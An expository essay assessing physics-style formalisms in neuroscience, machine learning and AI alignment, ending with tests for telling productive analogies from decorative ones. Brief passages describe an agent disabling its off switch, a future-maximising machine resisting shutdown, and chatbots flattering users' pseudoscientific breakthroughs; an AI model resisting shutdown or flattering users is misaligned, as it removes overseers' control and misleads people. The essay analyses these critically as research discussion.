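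One of Friston and colleagues' simulations shows how much the added model contributes. A simulated arm produces something like handwriting, with repeated shapes resembling the letters j and a. In its generative model, points attract the finger one after another, in an order set by the Lotka–Volterra equations. The arm moves to make the model's predictions come true, so it would have drawn different shapes with other points or another order.

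A free energy that behaves as expected also does not show that anything is performing inference. Pearson calculated a variational free energy for the chemical spots and found that it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. However, a simple measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). The equations that drive the spots contain no beliefs, and Pearson had fitted the generative model afterwards.

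Under this defence, researchers can also test the factual premise that cells or brains have steady states and blankets. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that it refers to a specific class of phenomena.

The practical methods do not depend on whether the free energy principle holds. In active inference, engineers build agents that choose actions by minimising a free energy. Biehl and colleagues explicitly exempt work that assumes such an agent from the start from their criticism. Aguilera and colleagues say that theories such as predictive coding, in which the brain constantly corrects its predictions, do not depend entirely on the principle, though they draw much of their intellectual support from it. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Friston's former students, says that when the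 work began, the principle was a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer's proposal has no beliefs in it. They define the causal entropy S(x, τ) as the entropy of all the paths that a system could follow from state x over a time τ. The system then feels a force

F = T ∇S(x, τ),

where T sets the strength of the force, which pushes the system towards states with more varied futures. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. In two further simulations, which they compared to tool use and social cooperation, a disk used a second disk to free a third from a tube, and two disks worked together to pull an object within reach.

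In *Comment*, a reply to their paper, Kappen (2013) argues that this force is zero in many cases. If time is divided into short steps and the noise has the same strength everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The total therefore does not depend on the starting point and has no slope. In continuous time, entropy has to be measured relative to some reference, and Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify one.

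Whether walls create a force depends on how the modeller describes them. Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells steps left or right with equal probability, but must step inwards from either end. Over two steps, the entropy of the walker's paths is 2 bits from the middle cell, 1.5 from the cells beside it and 1 from the ends, so the force points to the middle. If a walker at either end instead stays there or steps inwards with equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits from every cell and the force disappears. The modeller also chooses the time horizon and which parts of the system feel the force.

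The force also does not arise naturally. An ordinary pole on a cart falls over. To keep it upright, a controller would need to have a model of the cart, calculate many possible futures and then push. The proposal is therefore better understood as an objective that an engineer could give a machine than as a law that intelligent things obey.

### Proposals for safe AI

Some researchers hope to build safer AI on these ideas. In 2024 Lancelot Da Costa, Karl Friston and others outlined agents that would learn models of the world, including what other agents want, and use them to avoid harming those agents. An explicit model of the world could make such an agent easier to inspect than a large neural network whose goals nobody wrote down.

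The free energy principle does not provide an agent's goals. In active inference, an agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, which is the sum of ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is uncertainty about what the agent will observe in a given situation, and risk is the difference between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers, with the preferences expressed as prior probabilities. Suppose an agent can leave its off switch working or disable it, and there is no ambiguity. If its preferences give a working switch a probability of 0.9, leaving the switch alone has a risk of −log 0.9, or 0.11, and disabling it has a risk of 2.30. If the two probabilities are swapped, the agent minimises expected free energy equally well by disabling the switch.

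If the principle applies to everything that persists, it applies to dangerous agents too, so obeying it does not make an agent safe. Edgeworth's utilitarianism had the same difficulty, because souls that already obey a law cannot use it to decide how to act. A safety proposal must therefore add a way to obtain acceptable preferences, evidence that the finished system has them, and a reason to expect them to hold in unfamiliar situations. An agent could learn preferences from people's behaviour, but if it copied their choices exactly, it would copy their mistakes too.

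Keeping options open is a riskier goal, because a machine that maximises its own possible futures has a reason to resist being switched off, which would end nearly all of them. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should instead increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. Unlike causal entropy, empowerment does not rise just because the world becomes more random. But one person's options can include harming somebody else, so the designer still has to decide whose options count and which ones the assistant should not make available.

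## Symmetry and conservation laws in training and in moral theory

Noether's theorem has led researchers outside physics to look for conserved quantities. In neural networks, symmetries of the weights can produce quantities that stay constant during training. In AI alignment, a few writers have proposed that moral judgements also have symmetries, and that conservation laws could keep an AI's values stable in unfamiliar situations.

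### A conserved quantity in training

The smallest network that shows the effect has two weights, a and b, and gives the output f = abx for an input x. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, and so does any other rescaling of this kind. The loss therefore depends only on the product p = ab. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to p. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a is gb, and the slope with respect to b is ga. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves each weight against its own slope:

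da/dt = −gb, db/dt = −ga.

It follows that

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) use this "admittedly trivial" network as their first example in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, and point out that a² − b² stays constant whatever the training data.

The constant a² − b² determines which solution training finds. Suppose the loss is ½(ab − 2)², which is lowest for any of the infinitely many pairs of weights whose product is 2. A network that starts from a = √3 and b = 0 has a² − b² = 3 throughout training, so it must end at a = 2 and b = 1.

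The constant Q = a² − b² also affects how fast the network learns. The product changes at the rate dp/dt = −g(a² + b²), and a² + b² equals √(Q² + 4p²), so one equation for p replaces the two equations for the weights. When p is near zero, a network with Q = 3 learns three times as fast as one with Q = 1, and a network with Q = 0 barely moves. Zhao, Ganev and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, report that convergence speed depends on a conserved quantity in two-layer networks generally.

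Real training takes steps of a finite size η. One step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²).

In the example, g starts at −2, so with η = 0.1 the first step reduces a² − b² from 3 to 2.88. If η is ten times smaller, each step reduces it by a hundredth as much, but training takes ten times as many steps, so the total drift is about ten times smaller.

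### How this differs from Noether's theorem

In *Noether's Theorem in a Nutshell*, the mathematical physicist John Baez calls the slogan that every symmetry gives a conserved quantity a half-truth, because the original theorem applies only to theories with a Lagrangian. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, write that the theorem "does not directly apply" to gradient flow, which does not come from one. (Khang Nguyen is not the Timothy Nguyen who analysed gauge theory in economics.)

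Even a simple symmetry such as rotation has different consequences in mechanics and under gradient flow. A ball rolling without friction in a round bowl can circle forever with constant angular momentum. Under gradient flow, a point on a loss surface of the same shape slides straight to the bottom. Its angular momentum stays at zero, and its compass direction from the centre stays constant.

*Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) connects the two cases by adding friction. Noether's quantity then decays exponentially, and in the limit of very strong friction it is zero. In the two-weight network this quantity is a(da/dt) − b(db/dt), which is half the rate of change of a² − b², so a² − b² is constant when the quantity is zero.

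A symmetry doesn't always give a conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar look at a symmetry's generator, the direction in which it pushes the weights. In the two-weight network, the generator is (a, −b), the gradient of ½(a² − b²). In general, a generator is the gradient of a conserved quantity only if it passes the cross-derivative test that economists know as integrability. Nguyen and Montúfar's example, a network that multiplies its input by two 2×2 matrices, has four independent symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. The remaining symmetry, a rotation, restricts how the weights can move at each moment but does not limit where they can end up. Similarly, a car cannot move sideways, but a driver can get it into the space alongside by steering back and forth.

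Conservation laws rarely determine an outcome completely. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) note in *Noether* that symmetry restricts the path of training but does not fully determine it.

### Conservation laws in large networks

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out the laws for three common components of networks:

| Component | Change that leaves the loss the same | Constant under gradient flow |
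|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same number to a group of weights | Sum of the weights |
| Batch normalisation, which standardises a neuron's input | Multiply the neuron's weights by a positive number | Sum of their squares |
| Neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise | Scale incoming weights up and outgoing weights down | Difference between the two sums of squares |

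They then calculated how ordinary training breaks these laws. Training takes finite steps, and engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, at a rate λ. The sum in the first row then decays as e^(−λt). In the second row, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero while finite steps push them outwards, because each step is at right angles to the weights. These balance when each step turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree, regardless of the training images.

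Kunin and colleagues compared their formulas with the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and found an almost perfect match. The formulas for the squated weights use gradients measured during training, so their match confirms the accounting but not a forecast. But the researchers could forecast the exponential decay of the sums before training began. They also predicted that with enough momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next, the sums would oscillate like a weight on a spring, and the sums did.

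Researchers are still extending the list of laws. Marcotte and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts the independent laws in a network, and they found no new ones in the architectures they checked. Nguyen and Montúfar derived the complete set for grouped-query attention, a component of many language models. When they trained a language model with a constant step size, the laws held approximately while the model learned, but in long runs they held less well for some groups of weights.

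### Diacoumis's proposal

In February 2025, Diacoumis, in *Moral gauge theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested applying gauge symmetry to reward functions that learn from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Diacoumis worries that raters are biased, that moral theories disagree, that the learned scores may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that a model may exploit the gap between the scores and what people really want. Averaging over many raters may help with the first two problems, but not with unfamiliar situations. Diacoumis hoped that invariance would help there, and set up this correspondence:

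| Gauge theory | Moral judgement |
|---|---|
| Field φ(x) | Moral score of a text x |
| Gradient term in the action | Penalty for scoring similar texts differently |
| Potential V | Moral principles |
| Reference frame | Moral framework |
| Connection A | Rule for translating judgements between frameworks |
| Gauge-invariant quantity | Moral truth on which all frameworks agree |

The action is

S = ∫ [½|Dφ|² + V(φ) + curvature term] dx, with Dφ = ∇φ + Aφ,

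where the curvature term is the square of the connection's curvature, as in electromagnetism.

Diacoumis called the post speculative, described it as partly an attempt "to say more wrong things", and listed several objections. The post does not specify which group of transformations φ should be invariant under. Moral frameworks may be too different for any translation. Nobody can measure which symmetries are right, and Diacoumis was unsure how to build such a reward function, beyond perhaps adding a penalty to training.

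### What the action leaves out

The gradient term is an ordinary smoothness penalty. It could do harm by itself because some very similar texts deserve different scores, such as "He took the car with her permission" and "He took the car without her permission."

Someone has to supply the content of V, as with the bound information J in Frieden's physics. In the gauge version of the action, V depends only on φ. All three terms are then minimized together if the curvature is zero and φ has the same length everywhere. The action is therefore smallest when every text gets the same invariant score, whether it describes a rescue or a murder. Human ratings, or principles that refer to particular texts, could prevent this, but the moral judgements would then come from those ratings or principles.

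Diacoumis also uses the Boltzmann form of Bayes' theorem to argue that learning a reward function is equivalent to minimising an action, and that the mathematics of reward learning therefore "naturally admits these symmetries". But almost any distribution can take that form, including ones with no symmetry.

### Are moral frameworks like reference frames?

A developer can change a reward function in one way that, like a gauge transformation, has no observable effect. In the usual training method, if two answers to a prompt score 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent. Adding 100 to both scores leaves this prediction unchanged, and the number added can differ for every prompt, because only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

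Moral frameworks can recommend different actions. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible may approve of killing one person to save five, while someone who thinks killing is always wrong will not. If switching between their frameworks changes what an AI does, the switch is not a change of gauge.

Another problem is that the suggested transformations can turn good scores into bad ones. Diacoumis mentions rotations, which require φ to have at least two components. Suppose these measure fairness and welfare, and a text scores (3, 4). If each text can have its own rotation, the only invariant of φ at that text is its length, which is 5. But (−3, −4), which is bad in both respects, and (4, −3), which is fair but harmful, also have length 5. The invariant discards the direction, which contains exactly the information on which frameworks might disagree. If φ is a single number, as a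 reward is, only a flip of sign preserves its size, so the invariant φ² would be the same for praise and blame.

The connection could restore some of this information. After translating the score of one text into the frame of another, an observer can compare the directions of the two scores, so a text that everybody considers good could serve as a standard. But somebody has to choose both the standard and the connection. Nguyen made the same objection to the choice of connection in economics.

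*Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) also interprets moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, as a search for stable invariants, but presents this as a direction for research. The result of the search depends on which moral frameworks are included. Adding a framework can only reduce what they all agree on, and adding one that reverses every judgement would leave hardly anything. Choosing which to exclude is a moral decision that cannot be made using physics, as Weber objected to Ostwald. Agreement also doesn't prove that a judgement is true, since many ancient moral traditions accepted slavery.

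### Two examples of invariance

Diacoumis gives two examples in which invariance helps a network to generalise. In the first, a classifier learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fails on cows photographed on a beach. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that favours features which work equally well against every background. The method is a reasonable model for alignment research, but it needs no gauge field, and it relies on correctly labelled photographs. Everyone agrees that a cow on a beach is a cow, but people with different moral frameworks disagree about which labels are correct.

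The second example is a network that learns modular addition by placing numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Diacoumis argues that rotating every number by the same angle leaves the network's answers unchanged. This is a slip, because the sum of two angles rotates by twice as much as each number does. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. If every number moves forward one place, 5 sits where 6 was and 9 where 10 was. Adding those positions gives the fourth place, which now holds 3, not 2.

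Rotating the possible answers twice as far would repair the example, but the symmetry still would not be a gauge symmetry, which would allow a different rotation for each number. It also would not explain why the network generalises, because even a network that has only memorised its training data can compensate for rotated inputs if the weights in its next layer rotate back.

### Does Noether's theorem apply to a reward function?

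Diacoumis hopes that conservation laws for the moral field "would hold universally even out of distribution", meaning on inputs unlike the training data. A reward function assigns a number to each text, so it has no motion for a conservation law to constrain. The proposed action adds up contributions over texts, not over time. If it had a continuous symmetry, Noether's theorem would give a current in the space of texts, with as much flowing into any region as out of it. This would not imply that an AI's values stay the same as its abilities grow.

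The theorem also assumes that φ satisfies the equations derived from the action. A trained reward model might roughly satisfy them on familiar texts, but the conservation law was supposed to show whether it would do so on unfamiliar ones, so we cannot assume that it would.

The conservation laws of training cannot fill the gap, because they hold for any data. Suppose the two-weight network scores a kind act, represented by x = 1. Training moves the weights (a, b) from (√3, 0) to (2, 1) if the raters approve of kindness and the target is 2, or to (2, −1) if they approve of cruelty and the target is −2. In both cases a² − b² stays at 3, so checking it would not reveal which values the network had learned.

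### The proposed diagnostic

In the comments, Mitchell Porter recommended checking the Bayesian analogy against Shalizi's review of Frieden, and comparing the proposal with Weinstein's economics and Nguyen's critique. Diacoumis accepted that the wording had been "a little heavy-handed" and said that physics was meant as inspiration, not as something to derive from Bayesian analysis. Diacoumis replied to Nguyen's charge of triviality by saying that current reward functions are unlikely to have the proposed invariance already. This is probably true, but it does not answer the charge, because the same idea could be stated just as well in plain terms.

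Diacoumis conceded that it is unclear which connection would capture "true" moral behaviour, but suggested that looking for the right invariance could serve as a diagnostic, because a reward function that lacks it will not generalise well. This is the most useful idea in the discussion because researchers could test it.

Researchers could test whether invariance predicts how well reward models generalise by training several dozen models on different data. They would choose in advance some changes that should not affect a score, such as paraphrasing a text, translating it, or describing the same act in terms of rights instead of welfare. They would measure how much these changes alter each model's scores on familiar texts, then test the models on unfamiliar cases where people of different moral views agree on the answer. Invariance is a useful diagnostic if, among models equally accurate on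 familiar texts, the more invariant ones do better on the unfamiliar cases. The researchers would also need changes that should affect the score, such as replacing "with her permission" with "without her permission", because a model that gives every text the same score is perfectly invariant. To find out whether invariance causes better generalisation, they could train some of the models with a penalty for violating it.

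The experiment requires no action, connection or conservation law. A good result would support the ordinary idea that consistent judgements generalise better. Evidence for the gauge theory would have to come from testing a prediction that doesn't already follow from that idea.

### Alignment from equivariance

Another LessWrong post, *Alignment from equivariance*, uses symmetry more modestly. A network f is equivariant to a change T of its input if

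f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T′ is the corresponding change of the output. If someone shifts a photograph to the left, for example, an equivariant network's outline of the cow in it also shifts to the left. Convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, have this property built in. The post cites a 2019 result by Winkels and Cohen in which an equivariant network needed only a tenth of the usual training data.

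The moral example is a report of embezzlement by either Ahmed or Colin. Swapping the names in the report should swap them in the model's response and change nothing else. Anyone can check this by running the model on both versions, and a failure identifies a pair of inputs that the model treats inconsistently.

The post describes itself as a research direction and admits that it is not obvious how to build a network that is equivariant to a moral principle. For a name swap and a numerical reward R, there is a simple method. Let s(x) be the text x with the names swapped, and use the average

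R̄(x) = ½[R(x) + R(s(x))].

Swapping twice restores the original text, so R̄ gives both versions the same score for every input, including unfamiliar ones. If R gives Ahmed's version 0.8 and Colin's 0.4, R̄ gives both the average, 0.6. A commenter who designs equivariant networks made a similar point, that symmetries built into an architecture hold out of distribution. Moral gauge theory provides no such guarantee.

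The method guarantees only that both men get the same score, and 0.6 may be wrong for both. The symmetry also has exceptions. Asked whether Ahmed or Colin is the more common name in Cairo, a model should answer "Ahmed" even when the names in the question are swapped, but strict equivariance would force it to answer "Colin" after the swap. The post recognises part of this problem. It suggests that there might be reason to ask different questions if Ahmed or Colin were assaulted at random, though the same law should apply if their situations turned out to be identical. Most moral principles are harder to handle than name swaps, because no simple operation turns a cruel act into a kind one that is otherwise identical. Another commenter warned that equivariant networks often increase capabilities, so the method would not benefit safety alone.

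### Ethicophysics

*Ethicophysics I* (MadHatter, 2023), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, makes the most literal use of mechanics in this area. It treats love and hate as position, liking and disliking as velocity, and help and harm as force. It replaces Newton's second law with the claim that people come to like those who help them. It also defines "active subjective energy" with a formula modelled on kinetic energy. Its "Golden Theorem", partly based on Noether's methods, is that unethical actions have "real-world karmic consequences".

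The potential energy stands for whatever quantities are needed to make the total constant, so conservation is true by definition. If the active energy falls from 10 to 4, the potential energy must have risen by 6, whatever the people involved did. A real potential has to be defined separately, so that the sum could turn out not to be constant. The theorem also relies on discrete symmetries inspired by the Golden Rule, such as exchanging the places of two people. Like flipping the spins in the Ising model, these give no conserved quantity.

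One commenter noted that love and hate fade with time. MadHatter agreed that the model was idealised and suggested adding a term like air resistance. With friction, though, energy would no longer be conserved. They then agreed to treat love and hate as running totals that never decrease. This doesn't fit frictionless mechanics either, because any frictionless motion can also happen in reverse, which would make the totals fall.

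MadHatter invited readers to correct the physics and described the laws as approximate and statistical, since people can choose to act against them. Unless MadHatter specifies how often people do so, no observation could count against the laws. The sequel, *Ethicophysics II*, presents another approximate law, the "Conservation of Bullshit". A commenter who had skimmed it found little connection between the equations and the subject. MadHatter says karma works mainly because people turn against those they consider immoral. This is a claim about reciprocity, which game theorists and psychologists already study with repeated games and experiments, without needing a conserved energy.

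## Tests for telling a productive formal analogy from a decorative one

Anyone judging a new proposal should begin with the easiest checks. A reader can see what is wrong with a conservation law for karma in an afternoon, whereas mathematicians needed more than twenty years to prove Parisi's solution for spin glasses. The record of borrowed formalisms suggests eight tests, listed roughly from least to most effort. Most can be done on paper with only the proposal. Tests 6 and 7 also require knowledge of the field borrowing the formalism, and often require data. Test 8 applies only to claims about what is good or right.

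### Test 1: Does every symbol name something measurable?

One test is to write out the main equation and note beside each symbol how someone in the new field would measure it. A symbol needs no measurement if an engineer sets its value, as Hopfield did with his couplings, or if it drops out of the conclusion, as Poincaré required of Walras's utility.

A proposal fails if its conclusion depends on a quantity that nobody can measure or set. The Ising model of optimists and pessimists fails because the surveys behind it do not measure the coupling J.

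### Test 2: Does the new field meet the premises of the borrowed theorem?

One test is to list the theorem's premises and check each one. The analogy fails if any premise is false, unless someone can show that the conclusion still holds when the premise is only roughly true. For example, the conservation laws of neural network training assume infinitely small steps, but they pass because researchers can calculate how far finite steps break them.

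Diacoumis's use of Noether's theorem in moral gauge theory is the clearest failure, because a conservation law constrains how a system changes over time, and a reward function doesn't describe any such change.

### Test 3: Which terms did the author choose to fit?

One test is to mark every term the author was free to choose, then try to derive the opposite conclusion by changing only those terms. If that works, the conclusion came from those choices, not from the formalism.

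The equation that Frieden's procedure produces depends on the choice of bound information J. With j = 4q², it gives q″ = −q, the equation of a weight on a spring, which keeps returning to the middle. With j = −4q², the same steps give q″ = q, which describes a pencil starting to fall after being balanced on its tip. The procedure allows either choice. Choosing a term this way is acceptable if it then fits new cases, as Newton's law of gravity did.

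### Test 4: What is lost when the claim is restated without physics?

One test is to restate the claim for a specialist in the new field without any borrowed words, then ask what that person could now derive or check for the first time. The claim fails if the plain version is a tautology or something specialists already knew. This test is modeled on Nguyen's translation of the Malaney-Weinstein index, which showed that the general formula is a tautology.

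The test applies to the claim as it stands today. A formalism can fail it and still deserve credit for leading researchers to a method, as thermodynamics does for diffusion models.

### Test 5: Are the choices of coordinates, group or connection forced?

A physicist usually has a reason for choosing a particular symmetry group or connection, and experiments can show that the choice was wrong. In a new field, one test is to replace each of these choices with another permissible one and recalculate. The quickest version is to change the units. The analogy fails the test if its conclusion changes and nothing in the new field favours one choice over the other.

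The Malaney-Weinstein index fails this test. It can show inflation after prices and tastes have returned to their starting points, while a rule that uses the same tastes for both dates shows none. Geometry provides no basis for choosing between the two.

### Test 6: Can the new field derive the result from its own assumptions?

One test is whether the equation can be derived from what specialists in the receiving field already accept, without mentioning the field it came from. This is Humphreys' standard, and the heat equation for option prices meets it, because an economist can accept or dispute that equation without knowing anything about heat conduction.

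A proposal fails this test if the only reason to believe the equation in the new field is that it holds in the old one. Failing it is less final than failing the earlier tests, because direct measurement can replace a derivation, as it did for the Ising-type models of the retina.

### Test 7: Does it predict a number that a simpler rival does not?

One test is to compare the borrowed formalism's predictions with those of the simplest rival model. The reviewer should write down the rival before looking at the data, because a weak rival is easy to invent afterwards. If the rival does as well, the formalism adds nothing to prediction.

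The perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1 is a good example of a productive analogy. A short argument without physics shows that a student needs at least n labelled examples to learn its n weights, because each weight is one bit and each example supplies at most one bit. The replica method from physics gave a sharper answer, about 1.249n, which mathematicians later proved.

### Test 8: In ethics, does the formalism supply a value or assume one?

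One test is to reverse the values put into an argument and run it again. If the mathematics works equally well, the values are assumptions rather than results. Expected free energy is an example, since an agent that minimises it will keep or disable its off switch depending on the preferences it was given.

A proposal fails when its author presents an assumed value as a result of the mathematics, as Ostwald did with his energetic imperative. Assuming a value openly is not a failure, because every ethical argument has to assume one.

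### The cases scored

In the table, ✓ means a case passes the test, ~ means it passes in part, ✗ means it fails, and – means the test does not apply.

| Case | 1 Symbols | 2 Premises | 3 Fitted terms | 4 Plain words | 5 Choices | 6 Own derivation | 7 New number | 8 Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slutsky conditions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Edgeworth's greatest pleasure-energy | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
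| Ising model of optimists and pessimists | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| Heat equation for option prices | ✓ | ~ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ~ | – |
| Money as energy | ~ | ✗ | ~ | ✓ | – | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| Crashes as critical points | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | – | ~ | ✗ | – |
| Ergodicity economics | ✓ | ~ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ~ | – |
| Extreme physical information | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ~ | – |
| Gauge-theoretic price index | ~ | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ~ | ✗ | ✗ |
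| Hopfield's memory and its capacity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Loss surfaces as spin glasses | ✓ | ✗ | ~ | ✓ | – | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| Learning coefficients and susceptibilities | ✓ | ~ | ✓ | ~ | ~ | ✓ | ~ | – |
| Free energy principle | ~ | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ~ | ✗ | ~ |
| Causal entropic forces | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Conservation laws in training | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Moral gauge theory | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ~ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

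Many of the half marks are debatable. The Slutsky conditions get full marks on test 7 for predicting that two measured responses are equal, although an equality is not quite a number. Extreme physical information gets half a mark because its prediction about tumour growth is hard to test.

The tests are not equally important, so adding up the marks would be a mistake. The spin-glass account of loss surfaces has measurable symbols and a clear claim, but it still fails because it falsely assumes independent inputs. Test 3 is the most useful for the effort it takes. None of the cases that fail it passes test 7, which makes sense because someone who can adjust a term freely can match a number only after learning what it is.

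### Pursuing an idea and believing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that scientists can reasonably work on a theory that they would not yet accept. This matters here because some good borrowed formalisms would have failed these tests for decades. Bachelier's random walk of 1900 failed test 6 until the 1960s because it had no widely accepted economic justification. The replica method had more serious problems, since its mathematics was unproven and its first application to spin glasses gave an impossible result. A strict referee could have rejected both and set back two productive fields.

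A proposal can deserve further work long before it passes every test, as long as somebody can say what its main symbols might measure, which result would count against it, and roughly what it would take to find out. It deserves belief only if its premises hold in the new field or it has made a prediction that succeeded where a simpler rival failed.

A defence of pursuing a theory does not answer an objection to believing it. "It's early days" is a good answer to a critic who wants the work to stop, but not to one who asks whether a developer should rely on the theory when deciding that a model is safe to release. Diacoumis's post was openly speculative, which is fair enough on a forum. A company that used the same argument to reassure the public would need to meet the stricter standard of justifying belief in the theory.

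Researchers pursuing an analogy also need a point at which to stop. The spin-glass account of loss surfaces had one because its authors made definite predictions, and two of them later worked on the measurements that counted against a close match. Frieden's programme had no such point. Sixteen years after his first book, finding J still required prior knowledge of the physics.

### Hindsight and survivorship

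Three of the sixteen cases pass every test that applies to them. We can't infer from this how often borrowed formalisms succeed, because we know only about the ones that people used, such as Hopfield's network, and the failures that someone capable criticised. Samuelson's complaint that he had refereed too many papers on economic entropy suggests that far more attempts were forgotten.

The missing cases affect how strongly a pass suggests that an analogy is productive. Suppose the tests pass 90 per cent of productive analogies and 20 per cent of decorative ones. If half of all proposed analogies are productive, one that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being productive. If only one in twenty is productive, the chance falls to 19 per cent. These error rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but one in twenty is probably closer than half to the share of productive analogies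 that a journal editor or forum moderator sees.

Hindsight can also distort the scores. It is easy to see which terms Frieden chose to make the result fit now that Lavis and Streater have gone through the algebra, and easy to give Hopfield's network full marks for a capacity that other people calculated three years later. The tests also came from the cases scored in the table, so their agreement with the verdicts is no evidence that they work. In a fairer trial, several people would independently score new proposals, record the scores and revisit them after five or ten years.

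### Shannon's warning

An early text on vetting borrowed formalisms is less than two pages long. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a mathematical account of how much information a noisy channel can carry. By the mid-1950s, people were applying it to psychology, biology, economics and birdsong. *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, describes how the fashion grew. When *Fortune* was preparing a long article on the theory in 1953, Shannon asked the writer to tone down an opening that ranked it with relativity and quantum mechanics. The published version still suggested that peace and security might depend more on information theory than on Einstein's famous equation.

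In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should expand into fields such as management and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short note, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and warned that its prosperity could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

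Shannon's note already contains several of these tests. He described the core of information theory as a strictly deductive branch of mathematics and thought that anyone applying it elsewhere should first understand those foundations, which is the point of test 2. He added that finding an application is "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" but a slow process of forming hypotheses and checking them by experiment. For example, he wrote that if a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, not a mathematical one.

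In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Shannon's colleague Pierce (1973) judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. Robert Fano, another pioneer, blamed the name, which he said led many people to think the theory was about information itself rather than its transmission.

Shannon expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some of the results promising. He was right about that too. Within about a year of his note, John Kelly had started from the gambler's own problem and used the theory to find how fast a gambler's capital can grow. Jaynes had used Shannon's entropy to derive the Boltzmann distribution, stating exactly what his argument assumed.

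### Science metaphors in AI safety

AI safety researchers also borrow looser comparisons from the sciences, without equations. One of the best known likens evolution to a training process. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many humans use contraception. Writers use this comparison to explain inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than the objective it was trained on.

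The forum post *Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* objects that this assumes evolution has a goal and that we know what it is. One could equally say that evolution favours systems that are resilient and independent of their surroundings. On that reading, AI that replaced humanity would be a success for evolution, so the metaphor fails test 3.

The distinction between outer and inner alignment still passes test 4, because evolution only illustrates it. A researcher named Erik replied that most people in the field define the terms without evolution. Outer alignment means that the loss function describes what the developers want, and inner alignment means that the trained model is optimising for that loss.

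The same post criticises ontology identification, the attempt to translate an AI's internal concepts into human ones. Its supporters had compared the problem to a classical physicist trying to talk to a modern one. The post replies that a classical physicist can use a laser without understanding quantum mechanics, so translation is neither necessary for benefit nor sufficient for safety. Erik agreed, but said that the same is true of almost any research direction and that the useful question is whether it helps. That seems right. It is easy to find a flaw in an analogy, and the flaw refutes a research programme only if the programme has no other support.

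### Theories written with chatbots

Chatbots have made physics-styled theories much easier to produce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, describes conversations in which an AI repeatedly endorsed supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics. Users went from uncertainty to confident claims about quantum gravity or dark matter over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges. The AI called the work genius and rarely suggested consulting an expert.

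*PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven AI research agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with supposed evidence. The agents had to design and carry out a study, then write a paper supporting the claim. Their average times ranged from about 4 to 14 minutes, and they almost never refused. The best "resistance" score was 27.4 out of 100. This low score overstates the problem, because resistance is 100 minus a score that partly measures how well the paper is written, and the agents had instructions to support the claim.

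Agents preserved the original claim more faithfully in physics, engineering and earth science (about 86 out of 100) than in mathematics or mysticism (about 74). The proposed explanation is that agents can check a mathematical claim by calculation, and that mysticism doesn't look like science to begin with. Claims stated in the language of physics, including decorative analogies, invite formulas and experiments and are often hard to refute on the spot.

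The most practical guidance for people who may have fooled themselves is *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote in 2025. The warning signs include a long conversation with a model that keeps praising the idea, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, and words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". eggsyntax recommends three steps:

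1. Give a written summary to a leading model in a fresh session with memory turned off. Do not say that the work is yours, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
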